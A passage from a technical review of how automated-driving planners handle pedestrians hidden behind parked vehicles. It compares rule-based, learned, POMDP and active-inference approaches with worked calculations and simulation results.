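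*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that generated scenes may cover only a narrow range of rare events, and that visual flaws in them can bias a planner. Theodoridis and colleagues guarded against such bias by adding an equal number of scenes in which the inserted object stood harmlessly off the car's path, so that ReCogDrive would not learn to brake for any inserted object. Luo and colleagues discarded scenes in which a separate detector failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. When they left such checks out, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.804, but braking after the pedestrian emerged and progress in the controls both got worse. *OpenLongTail* (2026) also trains planners on generated rare events, but it reports results for complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, so they provide little evidence about hidden pedestrians.

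### Rules inside the training data

All of these examples come from something engineers wrote. Luo and colleagues used a rule-based driver, Theodoridis and colleagues a braking formula, Ma and colleagues a search through a fixed list of manoeuvres, and Nguyen and colleagues a modified rule-based expert. The recordings and streets are real, but near the hidden pedestrian the network has learned to imitate a hand-written rule, so it's hard to call such a planner purely data-driven in the situation that matters here.

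The arrangement still differs from putting the rule in the car. A network can apply what it learned to things nobody listed, as ReCogDrive did with the animals, but it applies the rule less reliably. After five rounds, ReCogDrive planned to be at or near 4 m/s in time in 63% of the relevant test moments, whereas a car with a written speed limit would do so every time its software recognised the parked vehicle. Engineers also can't inspect a network to find out when it will slow down, and being able to do that is a large part of what Graubohm and colleagues value in an explicit limit.

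The network also inherits the weaknesses of the teacher's numbers. The teacher's 4 m/s is slightly too fast for the walking child at 1 metre in the earlier example, and no speed is low enough for the running child, so a car that copies the teacher perfectly would still hit some children. But 4 m/s is also very slow for passing most vans. At that speed, driving past 500 metres of parked vehicles would take 125 seconds, compared with 60 at 30 km/h.

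The paired controls can't show whether slowing down is worthwhile, because the teacher slows to 4 m/s in them too. They penalise a planner for stopping at an empty van, but not for crawling past one. Since every scene with a pedestrian has one control, half of the test's parked vehicles hide a person, thousands of times more than the one van in 10,000 in the earlier example. The right speed depends on that frequency, but neither the teacher nor the networks trained on it estimate how likely a particular van is to hide someone.

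## Planning with probabilities about who may be hidden

The probability that a parked vehicle is hiding a person varies from vehicle to vehicle. A planner that responds only to visible road users in effect sets this probability to 0 for every vehicle, and a worst-case planner sets it to 1. Other planners estimate the probability, revise it as the car sees more, and weigh it against the time lost by slowing down. Most of them use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions step by step when the state of the world is only partly visible.

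### The parts of the model

For a car approaching a parked bus, a POMDP contains:

- The state, which includes the car's position and speed, whether a pedestrian is behind the bus and, if so, that person's position, speed and intention.
- The actions, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating.
- A transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action and covers the pedestrian's movements as well as the car's.
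- An observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
- A reward, which subtracts points for collisions, delay and harsh braking. A discount factor just below 1 makes later points count slightly less.

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) defines these parts for a street with parked obstacles. Its planner can brake at 1, 2 or 4 m/s², hold its speed, accelerate gently, or shift sideways within the lane. In the model, the sensors always detect a pedestrian in the open, with some error in position and speed, and never detect one behind an obstacle. To make the problem computable, the paper divides each quantity into steps. The car has 29 possible speeds and 5 positions in its lane, and the pedestrian has 27 distances ahead of the car, 11 positions across the road, 5 speeds and 7 directions.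 This gives about 1.5 million states for a single pedestrian.

Since the planner can't know which state is the true one, it keeps a belief, a probability for each of them. After every action and sensor reading it updates the belief:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(reading | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum moves the old probabilities forward in time, for example by letting an imagined pedestrian take a step. The first factor then raises the probabilities of states that fit the new reading and lowers those of states that don't. Finally, the planner rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

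### Updating on an empty view

Suppose the presence prior behind the bus is 0.05, meaning that before the car looks, there is a 5% chance that somebody is there. Suppose also that this person is equally likely to be in either half of the hidden area. The car moves forward and sees that one half is empty. If nobody is behind the bus, the car was certain to find that half empty. If somebody is, the chance was 0.5. Bayes' rule gives

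P(present | one half empty) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.975 ≈ 0.026

If the prior probability that a person is in the area is p, and the car sees that a fraction f of the area is empty, the probability that someone is in the unseen part is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf). With a prior of 0.05, a car that sees 80% of the area empty is left with about 0.010. The formula assumes that a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. If passengers usually wait near the front of the bus, so that there is an 80% chance that a hidden person would be in the half still out of view, the probability after seeing the other half empty is 0.040.

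Seeing nobody in the half that is now visible does not make the hidden half any safer. The probability that somebody is in the hidden half was 0.025 before the car moved and is now 0.026. It rises slightly because the example allows for at most one person, who can no longer be in the other half. The side of the bus looks the same whether or not somebody is standing behind it, so images of it provide no evidence either way.

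An error in updating the belief can make a car overconfident without any warning. Suppose engineers let each image of the side of the bus count as weak evidence that the space behind it is empty, reducing the weight of "somebody is there" by 10%. With an update every 0.2 seconds, as in Schratter and colleagues' planner, four seconds of looking at the side of the bus would lower the probability from 0.05 to about 0.006, although the car had learned nothing about that space. The next section describes a planner that resets its belief to prevent this decay.

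The belief resembles the hidden set of a worst-case planner, with a weight attached to each place. *Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) demonstrates this on recorded traffic. Its model puts up to two imagined pedestrians behind each occluding object and represents each pedestrian as a cloud of probability. As the car drives past a row of parked vehicles, some of the clouds shrink and others vanish. The examples are selected, so they illustrate how the update works but don't measure its accuracy.

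### From a probability to a speed

The probability of a collision is much lower than the presence prior, because most people behind a bus are not about to cross, and most of those who are will look first or step out when no car is close. Suppose that one in 50 people hidden by buses is about to cross, and that one in 500 of those steps out just in front of the car without looking. A presence probability of 0.026 then gives a chance of about one in a million that somebody does so.

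Take the earlier example of the walking child 1 metre from the car's path, for whom the car can stop in time only from 3.5 m/s or less. The cost of passing the bus at speed v is then

expected cost = 20/v + q × C × (w/10)²

The first term is the time in seconds to drive the 20 metres around the bus. In the second term, q is the probability that the child steps out, w is the impact speed in m/s, and C is the delay in seconds that would be as bad as hitting a child at 10 m/s. Treating harm as proportional to the square of the impact speed is a simplification. All the values of q and C here are invented.

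Let q be one in a million and C 10 million seconds, or nearly four months of delay. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car needs 2.4 seconds and the expected harm adds 4.0 seconds, for a total of 6.4 seconds. At 3.5 m/s, it can always stop for this child but needs 5.7 seconds. The total is lowest at 5.3 m/s, where the car needs 3.8 seconds and the expected harm adds 0.9 seconds, for a total of 4.7 seconds. If the child steps out, a car going at that speed still hits the child at 3.1 m/s. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, with a speed limit of 30 km/h.

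| Chance that the child steps out | Best speed if C is 10 million seconds | Best speed if C is 100 million seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 8.3 m/s (hits at 6.3 m/s) | 8.3 m/s (hits at 6.3 m/s) |
| 1 in 10 million | 8.3 m/s (hits at 6.3 m/s) | 5.3 m/s (hits at 3.1 m/s) |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.3 m/s (hits at 3.1 m/s) | 3.5 m/s (stops in time) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 m/s (stops in time) | 3.5 m/s (stops in time) |

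Only the product of q and C affects the best speed, so a tenfold higher probability has the same effect as a tenfold higher cost. With the original presence prior of 0.05, the chance that the child steps out is two in a million, and the best speed in the middle column is 4.4 m/s. The best speed rises to 5.3 m/s once the car has seen that half of the area is empty and updated its belief.

Schratter and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. The car drove more slowly when they raised the assumed probability that a pedestrian appears from behind an obstacle, and it drove faster, collided more often and needed more emergency braking when they lowered it. Their tests used crossing scenarios from Euro NCAP at 50 km/h, with the pedestrian hitting different points along the car's front, plus three scenarios that needed no braking, including one with the parked obstacle but no pedestrian.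 They compared the POMDP planner with an automatic emergency brake, which responds only to visible pedestrians but can brake at 10 m/s², and with a combination of both.

| | Emergency brake alone | POMDP planner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency brakings | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Average speed | 43.5 km/h | 30.2 km/h | 32.7 km/h |

With the emergency brake as a backup, the planner could pass obstacles slightly faster. Both versions of the planner slowed even when nobody was behind the obstacle. The zero collisions are less impressive because Schratter and colleagues tuned the settings on these same scenarios to avoid collisions and maximize average speed. The appearance probability was one of those settings, so it doesn't describe how often people really step out.

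### Solving the problem in advance

The calculation above picks one speed for the whole approach. A real planner chooses again several times a second, and its view will improve as the car gets closer, so the best action now depends on the best actions later. Dynamic programming handles this by working backwards, assigning values to the states at the end of the drive, then to those one step earlier, and so on until a table covers every state and action.

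Thornton used this method in 2018 for the crosswalk hidden by a large stationary vehicle. The state consisted of the car's speed in steps of 1 m/s, its position along a 60-metre path in half-metre steps, and whether a pedestrian was crossing. The planner chose a percentage of the normal speed, in steps of ten percentage points. It earned 100 points for reaching the end of the path, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 m/s when it could not see a pedestrian.

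The planner can't compute an exact solution because it would need a value for every possible belief, and there are infinitely many. Thornton and Schratter et al. both used an approximation called QMDP, which first works out how good each action would be if the planner knew the true state, then averages these values using the belief as weights. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so the planner gives no value to the better view it could get by moving sideways or creeping forward. Thornton argued that this did no harm because none of the planner's actions served to gather information. But slowing down or moving over near a parked bus does gather information, and QMDP omits that part of the benefit.

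The starting belief probably helped make Thornton's car so slow that it got stuck behind the vehicle. It gave every state the same probability, so the planner began with a 50% chance that somebody was crossing. The model also assumed that a pedestrian on the crosswalk stands still. Both tests had a pedestrian on the crosswalk, hidden in one and exposed in the other, so they don't show how the car would have behaved at an empty crosswalk. Thornton said the observation model needed the most improvement.

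### Searching while the car drives

A table made in advance covers only the streets and the number of road users that engineers put into it. Online planners instead work out the next action during the drive. *DESPOT* (2016), which describes a widely used online planner, explains why online planning is hard. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, and the number of possible action and observation histories grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 action sequences. If each step could bring any of ten sensor readings, there would be about 590 trillion histories.

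Online planners therefore sample the possible futures:

1. Draw a possible world from the belief. With a presence probability of 0.026, about 26 of every 1,000 draws have somebody behind the bus.
2. Pick an action, move everyone forward, and draw what the sensors would then detect.
3. Add up the reward and repeat until the planning horizon.
4. Add the result to a tree whose branches are actions and observations, and favour the branches that have done well so far.
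5. When time runs out, carry out the first action of the best branch, update the belief with the real sensor reading, and start again.

DESPOT limits its search tree to a fixed set of sampled futures, and its developers ran it in real time on a self-driving golf cart among many pedestrians.

Nyberg and colleagues object that such sampling handles rare events badly and tends to produce jerky driving. For example, if a child steps out in one of every million futures, a search that samples 10,000 futures has about a 1% chance of including such a future. In about 99% of planning cycles, it plans as if nobody could appear. Engineers can make the search sample dangerous futures more often than they would occur and reduce their weight in the average to compensate.

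The computing time depends on how fast the planner can simulate one future. Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, notes that a search may call its model thousands to millions of times per planning cycle. Zhang's first version took 50 to 600 microseconds per sampled future, depending on whether the scene contained 10 or 70 objects, and spent much of that time checking the car for collisions with each object in turn. Zhang then precomputed maps of which ground would be occupied at each future moment, so the search only had to look up the car's position, which cut the time to between 2.5 and 3.5 microseconds. In a half-second cycle, that would allow well over 100,000 futures instead of as few as 800, although building the maps takes 6 to 43 milliseconds and the search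 tree grew only 10 to 35 times larger. In a simulated street with 80 objects, only the faster version found safe plans in time.

Speed is a much weaker objection to POMDP planners now than in 2021, when Koç and colleagues dismissed them as too slow for practical use. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) describes a planner that builds its search tree 227 to 1,073 times faster on ordinary processors. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, its driving score stops improving after about 14 milliseconds of planning. But the planner uses the QMDP approximation, which does not account for the value of gathering information, and the nuPlan score measures general driving rather than how the planner handles hidden pedestrians. Other researchers speed up the search with neural networks, which a later section covers.

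### Phantom pedestrians that may not appear

*Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, a 2021 paper by Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues at the car-parts maker ZF and the Technical University of Munich, combines online search with phantom pedestrians. The thesis builds on this paper. The planner uses a map to find crosswalks and bus stops along the route and places phantom pedestrians there at the edge of the visible area, ready to cross at 1.25 m/s. At each simulated step, it randomly decides whether a phantom appears, whereas a worst-case planner assumes that every phantom walks out. A phantom that doesn't appear stays at the edge of the visible area, which moves as the car moves.

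The probability of appearing has two parts:

P(appears) = K × (D − d)/D + u/L, up to a maximum of 1

The first part of the probability that a phantom appears depends on the place. It equals K at a crosswalk or bus stop and falls to zero as the phantom's distance d from it reaches D. The second part grows with u, the length of newly visible ground, and L is the length that contains one pedestrian on average in the model. The thesis uses K = 0.2, D = 1 metre and L = 5 metres. A phantom at a crosswalk therefore appears with a probability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 when the next step would reveal one more metre.

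The planner loses 100,000 points for hitting a real road user and 10,000 for hitting a phantom. It also loses 200 points for each m/s below the desired speed, and 675 for braking or accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the strongest it can choose. If a phantom has a 0.4 probability of appearing, the planner loses 4,000 points on average by driving into its path, so slowing down is clearly better. The smaller penalty for phantoms has the same effect as dividing the appearance probability by ten, to 4%. That is only a little more realistic, since people step out in front of cars far less often.

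Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in simulation against one that had everyone's position and a worst-case planner that assumed every phantom walks out at full speed. In the first pedestrian test, a parked vehicle partly hid a crosswalk that two people were about to use, at 1.5 and 1.0 m/s. The planner crept forward until it detected them, stopped, and waited until they had left the road completely, because they could have hidden others coming the other way. In the second test, the car left a bus stop while a passenger crossed in front of the bus at 0.8 m/s. The planner avoided the passenger and stayed slow until it could detect more of the road. The worst-case planner ended in deadlock in both tests.

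The thesis reports each pedestrian test as the speed curve of a single run, so it gives no collision rates. None of the pedestrians ran. The planner can't brake harder than 1.5 m/s², so it needs more than 21 metres to stop from 8 m/s and would need a separate emergency brake for a child who appears at close range. When the crosswalk test was repeated with nobody there, the planner still slowed and crept across.

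The thesis also reports larger tests, but with hidden vehicles at a blind intersection. In 500 runs with a vehicle approaching out of sight, the planner collided in 1.2% and failed to get through in time in 2%. It averaged 5.05 m/s, against 6.26 m/s for the planner that had full information. When no other vehicle was coming, it never collided, but it ran out of time in 3% of the runs.

A single test in the thesis shows the danger of a prior of exactly zero. The planner gave zero probability to a road user coming out of a hidden side road without the right of way. When a cyclist did so, the car hit the cyclist without slowing down first. Hints of a hidden person, such as a shadow or a moving reflection, could never raise a zero prior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor based on the evidence, and the result is still zero.

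### Where the numbers come from

K, D and L in the Munich work are engineers' choices. Koç and colleagues tried to infer the probability from what the car can see. Their formula adds up weighted cues and turns the total into a probability:

P(emergence) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score depends on the density of parked cars, the number of visible pedestrians, and the distances to the nearest crosswalk, parked car and pedestrian. A score of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, and one more point raises it to 12%. Koç and colleagues chose the weights by hand and say that better ones may exist. They used the formula to avoid the full belief update. The car picks one of three target speeds according to the estimated risk.

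Koç and colleagues compared their car with three simpler ones on a simulated 96-metre road, with 1,000 runs for each of three levels of crowding. At the middle level, their car finished safely in 986 runs. A car driving at the 30 km/h limit did so in 652, one at a constant 20 km/h in 916, and one that slowed to 10 km/h only near crosswalks in 856. They didn't report travel times, so part of the gain may come from driving more slowly. A fairer comparison would use a constant-speed car that takes equally long.

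Newer methods learn the cues from data. For *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning*, Melo, Martín and colleagues (2024) collected 99 short videos, 40 from Spanish roads and 59 from a simulator, and labelled where pedestrians were hidden. Other vehicles were the most useful cue. In scenes with a hidden pedestrian, they were usually slowing, often with their brake lights on. Zebra crossings were a poor cue by themselves, because they were more common in scenes without pedestrians. The method learns from these labels how strongly each cue is associated with a hidden pedestrian, then combines the cues by Bayes' rule to predict whether somebody will be hidden 30 frames (a little over a second) later. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

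The score comes from only 17 test videos, and it doesn't carry over to ordinary streets because 70 of the dataset's 99 videos contain a hidden pedestrian. Suppose a detector finds 91% of hidden pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes. If one scene in four has a hidden pedestrian, 86% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in 1,000 does, fewer than 2% are. A planner can therefore use a learned cue to update its prior probability that someone is hidden, but it still needs data on how often people are there to set that prior.

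*Don't double it* (2026) trains a network on the movements of visible road users to predict which hidden areas are occupied, and whether by a car, a pedestrian or a bicycle. A planner could use these predictions to set a different prior probability for each van that someone is hidden behind it. Planners often treat all occlusions with the same caution, a problem that *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) addresses. It ranks hidden road users by how much knowing about each one would change the car's plan, and uses the ranking to teach vision-language models which ones matter. The ranking estimates the consequences in the earlier formula but not the probability, and a planner needs both.

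The thesis also lets the car revise the prior using traffic mirrors and messages from roadside cameras. In one test, the car still slowed when a camera covered only the area close to a crosswalk, because somebody could have walked in from just outside the camera's view. When the camera covered more of the surroundings, the car drove straight through. The planner relies on an empty camera view only for as long as a pedestrian would need to walk from its edge to the crossing, and discards messages older than a second. However, it adds a fixed amount to the probability or subtracts one instead of applying Bayes' rule, so a mirror that shows nobody can lower an appearance probability of 0.4 to zero. If the mirror system missed one person in ten, Bayes' rule would leave about 0.06.

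### Objections

Critics point out that the priors are hard to calibrate. To check an estimate of one in a million against ten cases, a fleet would have to pass about ten million vans. The best speed is also sensitive to errors. In the example, doubling the probability lowers it from 5.3 to 4.4 m/s, and a roughly 20-fold increase lowers it from full speed to 3.5 m/s. Defenders can reply that every planner contains a prior, and that 0 and 1 are worse estimates than most. They can also reply that how often people step out depends mainly on the street and its users, so recordings remain useful when a company changes its software. Neither reply helps much in places where the fleet has little data and the engineers' guess still determines the speed.

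A more fundamental objection is that minimising expected cost accepts some harm. In the one-in-a-million case, a fleet that passes 100 million vans a year at 5.3 m/s would hit about 100 children, each at 3.1 m/s. Driving at 3.5 m/s would prevent all of these collisions and add about six years to the passengers' total travel time, or 22 days for each child. Many people would choose the slower speed, which implies a higher C than the example uses. A single total also does not show that the passengers gain the time while the children suffer the injuries.

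The usual reply is that any car that passes a van at a useful speed makes the same trade. A hand-written limit of 20 km/h allows a collision with the walking child at 3.4 m/s, but nobody has to state how they weighed that collision against delay. A POMDP makes the trade explicit, but regulators and the public can dispute it only if developers publish the numbers. Engineers can also add a limit that applies whatever the probabilities are. A maximum impact speed of 2 m/s with the walking child, for example, would hold the car to 4.4 m/s whenever it passes a van at 1 metre. But such a limit brings back some of the over-caution that the probabilities were meant to remove.

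Finally, a low expected cost doesn't guarantee that the car won't hit anyone, and an online search that relies on sampling may also miss the dangerous case. Nyberg and colleagues prefer reachable sets for this reason, though the guarantees from reachable sets also depend on conditions. The thesis adds a checker based on the RSS rules to its planning framework, but the checker wouldn't cover a child who darts out, because of the assumptions RSS lets a car make about hidden children.

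## Active inference and a four-way comparison of planners

The POMDPs in the previous section don't reward the car for looking. A better view behind a bus has value only if it lets the car drive faster or more safely a moment later, and the QMDP shortcut leaves out even that benefit. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues presented a POMDP planner that rewards a better view in itself, following a theory called active inference. They compared it with a reactive planner, a rule-based planner and a learned planner in the same simulated street. They state in their abstract that rule-based and purely data-driven methods struggle with hidden pedestrians because the situation is so uncertain, and the comparison is their main evidence for this.

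### One score for reaching goals and gaining information

Active inference comes from computational neuroscience, where it serves as a general account of how living things perceive and act. To plan, an agent compares possible sequences of actions and gives each a single score, the expected free energy. Lower is better:

expected free energy = −(match between expected and preferred outcomes) − (information the agent expects to gain)

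Engström, Wei and colleagues, half of whom worked at Waymo, applied this to driving past a parked bus in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023, journal version 2024). They wrote each of the driver's preferences as a probability distribution. Preferred speed follows a bell curve centred on 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and preferred acceleration follows one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Taking logarithms turns these curves into penalties. In each 0.2-second step, driving at 8 m/s instead of 10 adds a penalty of 2 points, and so does braking at 1 m/s². Coming too close to a pedestrian adds a far larger penalty than either.

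The information term uses the same scale, in units called nats. The expected gain from looking behind the bus depends on how unsure the car is that somebody is there. The gain is 0.69 nats when the car's prior probability that somebody is there is 0.5, 0.50 nats when it is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.001 nats when it is one in 10,000.

With a presence prior of 0.2 and no room to move sideways, the simulated car slowed on the approach and sped up once it could see behind the bus. The information term made no difference here, because driving forward both made progress and improved the view. When the car could also move sideways within its lane, it shifted left, saw behind the bus after about 2 seconds instead of 3, and sped up earlier. With a prior of zero, it drove straight on at full speed. No pedestrian was present in any of these runs.

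The separate term for information partly makes up for a weakness in how these planners search. A sensible plan for the bus is "move left and look, then speed up if nobody is there and brake if somebody is". But the planners of Engström and colleagues and Chen and colleagues score fixed sequences of actions, which cannot include such conditions. Moving left and then speeding up hits the pedestrian in some of the imagined futures, while moving left and then braking wastes time in the others. Neither sequence's score includes the benefit of choosing between speeding up and braking after getting a better view.

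Wei (2024) showed mathematically in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the information term closes part of the gap between such a planner and the best possible POMDP policy. The term therefore partly substitutes for the branching search that the previous section's online planners carry out directly. Wei also warns that it can distract an agent from its task by making it collect information it has no use for.

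Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, see an advantage in active inference having no weight to tune. In other methods that reward information, an engineer must choose its weight for each task, whereas active inference fixes the weight at one when the reward and information terms are both in nats. In their experiments, planning with this weight generally did at least as well as planning for reward alone over the same number of steps. The exception was a simple test problem where the penalty for a wrong answer was no larger than the reward for a right one, and the planner gathered too much information.

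Engineers still set the balance, though, because they choose the preferences. If the standard deviation of the preferred speed doubles to 2 m/s, the penalty for driving at 8 m/s falls from 2 points per step to 0.5, and the same information justifies four times as much delay. The proof by Cooper and Velasquez also covers only problems in which gathering information doesn't change the hidden state, which excludes a pedestrian who starts walking because the car approaches.

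### Particles and Conditional Reset

In the planner built by Chen and colleagues, the belief consists of 100 particles. Each particle is one complete guess about the street, including whether a pedestrian is there, where they are and how they are moving. It has a weight, and it stores the place where its pedestrian started. With a presence prior of 0.8, about 80 of the particles begin with a pedestrian. The planner updates them as follows:

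1. Move each imagined pedestrian forward using a movement model with some randomness.
2. Work out whether the car should now be able to see that pedestrian, or the place where they started.
3. If the sensors detect nobody and both of those places are still hidden, put the imagined pedestrian back at the starting place. This step is called Conditional Reset.
4. Raise the weights of particles that fit the sensor readings and lower the others. Once a real pedestrian is in view, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, corrects the estimated position and speed.
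5. Copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.

Without the reset in step 3, the belief that somebody was there fell to zero while the view was still blocked. The car sped up, first saw the pedestrian after about 4.2 seconds, and hit them. With the reset, the belief stayed above zero, and the car slowed down and passed safely.

Chen and colleagues explain the decay as a conflict between prediction and observation. The movement model lets the imagined pedestrians walk out into the road, but the sensors show an empty road. Particles that contain a pedestrian therefore lose weight, and particles without one, which match the readings, come to dominate. For example, if the model moves half of the remaining hidden pedestrians into view every half second and nobody appears, Bayes' rule lowers a belief of 0.8 to 0.67 after half a second, 0.5 after one second, and less than 0.02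 after four.

That calculation is correct for people who leave at such a rate, since four seconds of empty road would then be good evidence that nobody is there. But the simulated pedestrians wait until the car is near. The error therefore comes from the movement model, which brings people out too early. The observation model is not at fault, because a particle loses no weight when its pedestrian stays behind the bus. With a correct observation model and a movement model that lets people wait, the belief would fall only as far as it should, and in principle the planner would not need the reset. In practice, a filter with only 100 particles can still lose its last few pedestrians by chance, and then it has no way to get them back.

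The planner of Engström and colleagues fits this explanation. Its imagined pedestrian stands at a fixed place until the car can see that place, so the belief stays at 0.2 for the whole approach without a reset. Conditional Reset has much the same effect because it runs at every step, which keeps an imagined pedestrian close to its starting place while that place is hidden.

To justify the reset, Chen and colleagues argue that changing a belief without evidence moves it away from the truth. This holds when the images show only the side of a bus, but an empty road is evidence against a pedestrian who should have stepped out by now, and the reset discards it. That error makes the car slower but not more dangerous. A more worrying error occurs when the starting place comes into view and is empty. The planner then rules out the particle's pedestrian, even though a real person could have walked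 along behind the bus to another hidden spot. This can't happen in the simulation, because its pedestrians only move at right angles to the road.

The evidence for the reset is a single scenario, driven once with it and once without it, so the rate at which it prevents collisions is unknown.

### Hypothesis Injection and the choice of action

Even an accurate belief about where a pedestrian is is little help in predicting what they will do next. In Hypothesis Injection, the planner makes a temporary copy of its belief before each search and assigns an unusual manoeuvre to a fraction of the particles, so that the imagined pedestrians suddenly surge forward, reverse or freeze. The planner uses the copy only to choose its action, so these imagined manoeuvres never affect its estimate of what is actually there.

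Hypothesis Injection does not reduce the weight of these manoeuvres to compensate for adding them, unlike the oversampling of dangerous futures in the previous section. With an injection ratio of 0.3, the planner chooses its action as if about three in ten pedestrians would do something abrupt. This makes it deliberately pessimistic, though less so than a worst-case planner.

The planner then searches for an action:

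1. Draw 100 candidate sequences, each with 40 steps of forward and sideways acceleration. At 0.1 seconds per step, this covers four seconds.
2. Play each sequence against all the particles and calculate its expected free energy. The information part measures how uncertain the planner is, at each step, whether a pedestrian will be visible.
3. Keep the best sequences, draw new ones that resemble them, and repeat. The planner does this eight times.
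4. Take a weighted average of the sequences, with much larger weights for those with the best scores.
5. Carry out the first action of the result and start again.

The repeated narrowing in step 3 matters because averaging different kinds of plans can be dangerous. A car might avoid a pedestrian by stopping or by getting past first, but averaging these two plans gives a medium speed at which the car hits the pedestrian. After the narrowing, most of the sequences left to average should belong to the same kind of plan.

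On a single graphics card, one planning step took 17.7 milliseconds. With 500 particles and 400 candidate sequences, it took 89 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for ten decisions per second.

### The simulated street

The car starts at 10 m/s and passes 1 metre from the side of an obstacle 10 metres long and 4 metres wide. The pedestrian starts hidden near the obstacle's far end, about 3 metres to the side of the car's path. They set off when the car comes within a distance that varies from 10 to 25 metres. A pedestrian who gets within 1 metre of the car counts as a collision.

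Chen and colleagues programmed five pedestrian behaviours. A pedestrian may hesitate, switching between walking, stopping and stepping back. They may stop in the middle of the road, turn back halfway, or start slowly and then sprint when the car is close. In the "sudden appearance" case, they rush out when the car is 10 to 15 metres away. The team tested each planner in 600 runs, 120 for each behaviour, and randomly varied the starting places, speeds and timing.

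The reactive planner uses a similar sampling search but ignores anyone it can't see. The rule-based planner adds one rule to the reactive planner, which slows the car to a constant low speed near the obstacle. PPO-LSTM is a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The active-inference planner had a presence prior of 0.8 and an injection ratio of 0.3. The table shows how often each planner hit the pedestrian, and the last row gives the average duration of the collision-free runs.

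| Pedestrian's behaviour | Reactive | Rule-based | PPO-LSTM | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates | 63.3% | 15.0% | 59.2% | 3.3% |
| Stops in the road | 80.0% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns back | 67.5% | 20.8% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Starts slowly, then sprints | 100% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| Appears suddenly | 100% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All behaviours | 82.2% | 41.3% | 27.5% | 5.3% |
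| Time to pass | 6.5 s | 7.8 s | 4.2 s | 8.7 s |

The rule halved the reactive planner's collisions. It worked well with pedestrians who stop or hesitate but helped little with those who rush out. The car can't have slowed much or for long, because its collision-free runs took only about 1.3 seconds longer than those of a car that didn't try to slow.

PPO-LSTM probably avoided the sudden pedestrians by speeding up. Its collision-free runs took 4.2 seconds, against 6.4 seconds for the car that did not slow. If that car kept its starting speed of 10 m/s, PPO-LSTM averaged about 15 m/s. A pedestrian who accelerates from rest at 6 m/s² needs one second to reach the car's path. A car that is 12.5 metres away when the pedestrian starts moving takes 1.25 seconds to arrive at 10 m/s but 0.8 seconds at 15 m/s, so the faster car gets past first. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the network had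 learned to rush past obstacles, and observed that it drove nearly the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared. This worked badly with pedestrians who hesitate in the road.

The test records whether the car hit somebody but not how fast it was going, so a collision after hard braking counts the same as one at a higher speed. This probably makes PPO-LSTM look safer than it is, since a collision at 54 km/h would give an adult a more than 50% chance of serious or fatal injury on Monfort and Mueller's curve.

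### Where the improvement came from

Chen and colleagues also varied the presence prior and the injection ratio, keeping the rest of their planner the same.

| Presence prior | Injection ratio | Collisions | Time to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9.5% | 8.0 s |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 8.0 s |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |
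| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3% | 9.1 s |

The presence prior had the larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 removed about 70 percentage points of collisions, while raising the injection ratio from 0 to 0.8 removed about 7. The first row is an extreme case, however, because Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of zero. The planner's probability of a pedestrian may therefore have stayed at zero even when one was in plain view. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, this car took no evasive action. The reactive planner, which does respond to visible pedestrians, nevertheless collided more often (82.2%). Braking too late to stop may have kept it from getting past first.

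In the table, at a presence prior of 0.4, the active-inference planner took as long as the rule-based planner, 7.8 seconds, but collided in 12.0% of runs instead of 41.3%. At a prior of 0.2, it was both faster and safer than the rule-based planner, so its lower collision rate was not just a result of driving more slowly. The times exclude runs that ended in a collision, which makes the comparison somewhat less exact, but the gap in collisions is large. The active-inference planner probably did better because it could slow down where it mattered, move sideways for a better view, and choose a different response depending on when the pedestrian appeared.

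Hypothesis Injection helped most with pedestrians who start slowly and then sprint. With an injection ratio of 0.8, the collision rate fell from 19.2% to 1.7%, but the average time to pass them rose from 7.7 to 10.4 seconds. The rate did not fall steadily as the ratio increased. It was 24.2% at a ratio of 0.1, though the difference from 19.2% is within the range of chance. For pedestrians who turn back, the rate fell from 21.7% to 7.5% at a ratio of 0.3 and was 9.2% at 0.8.

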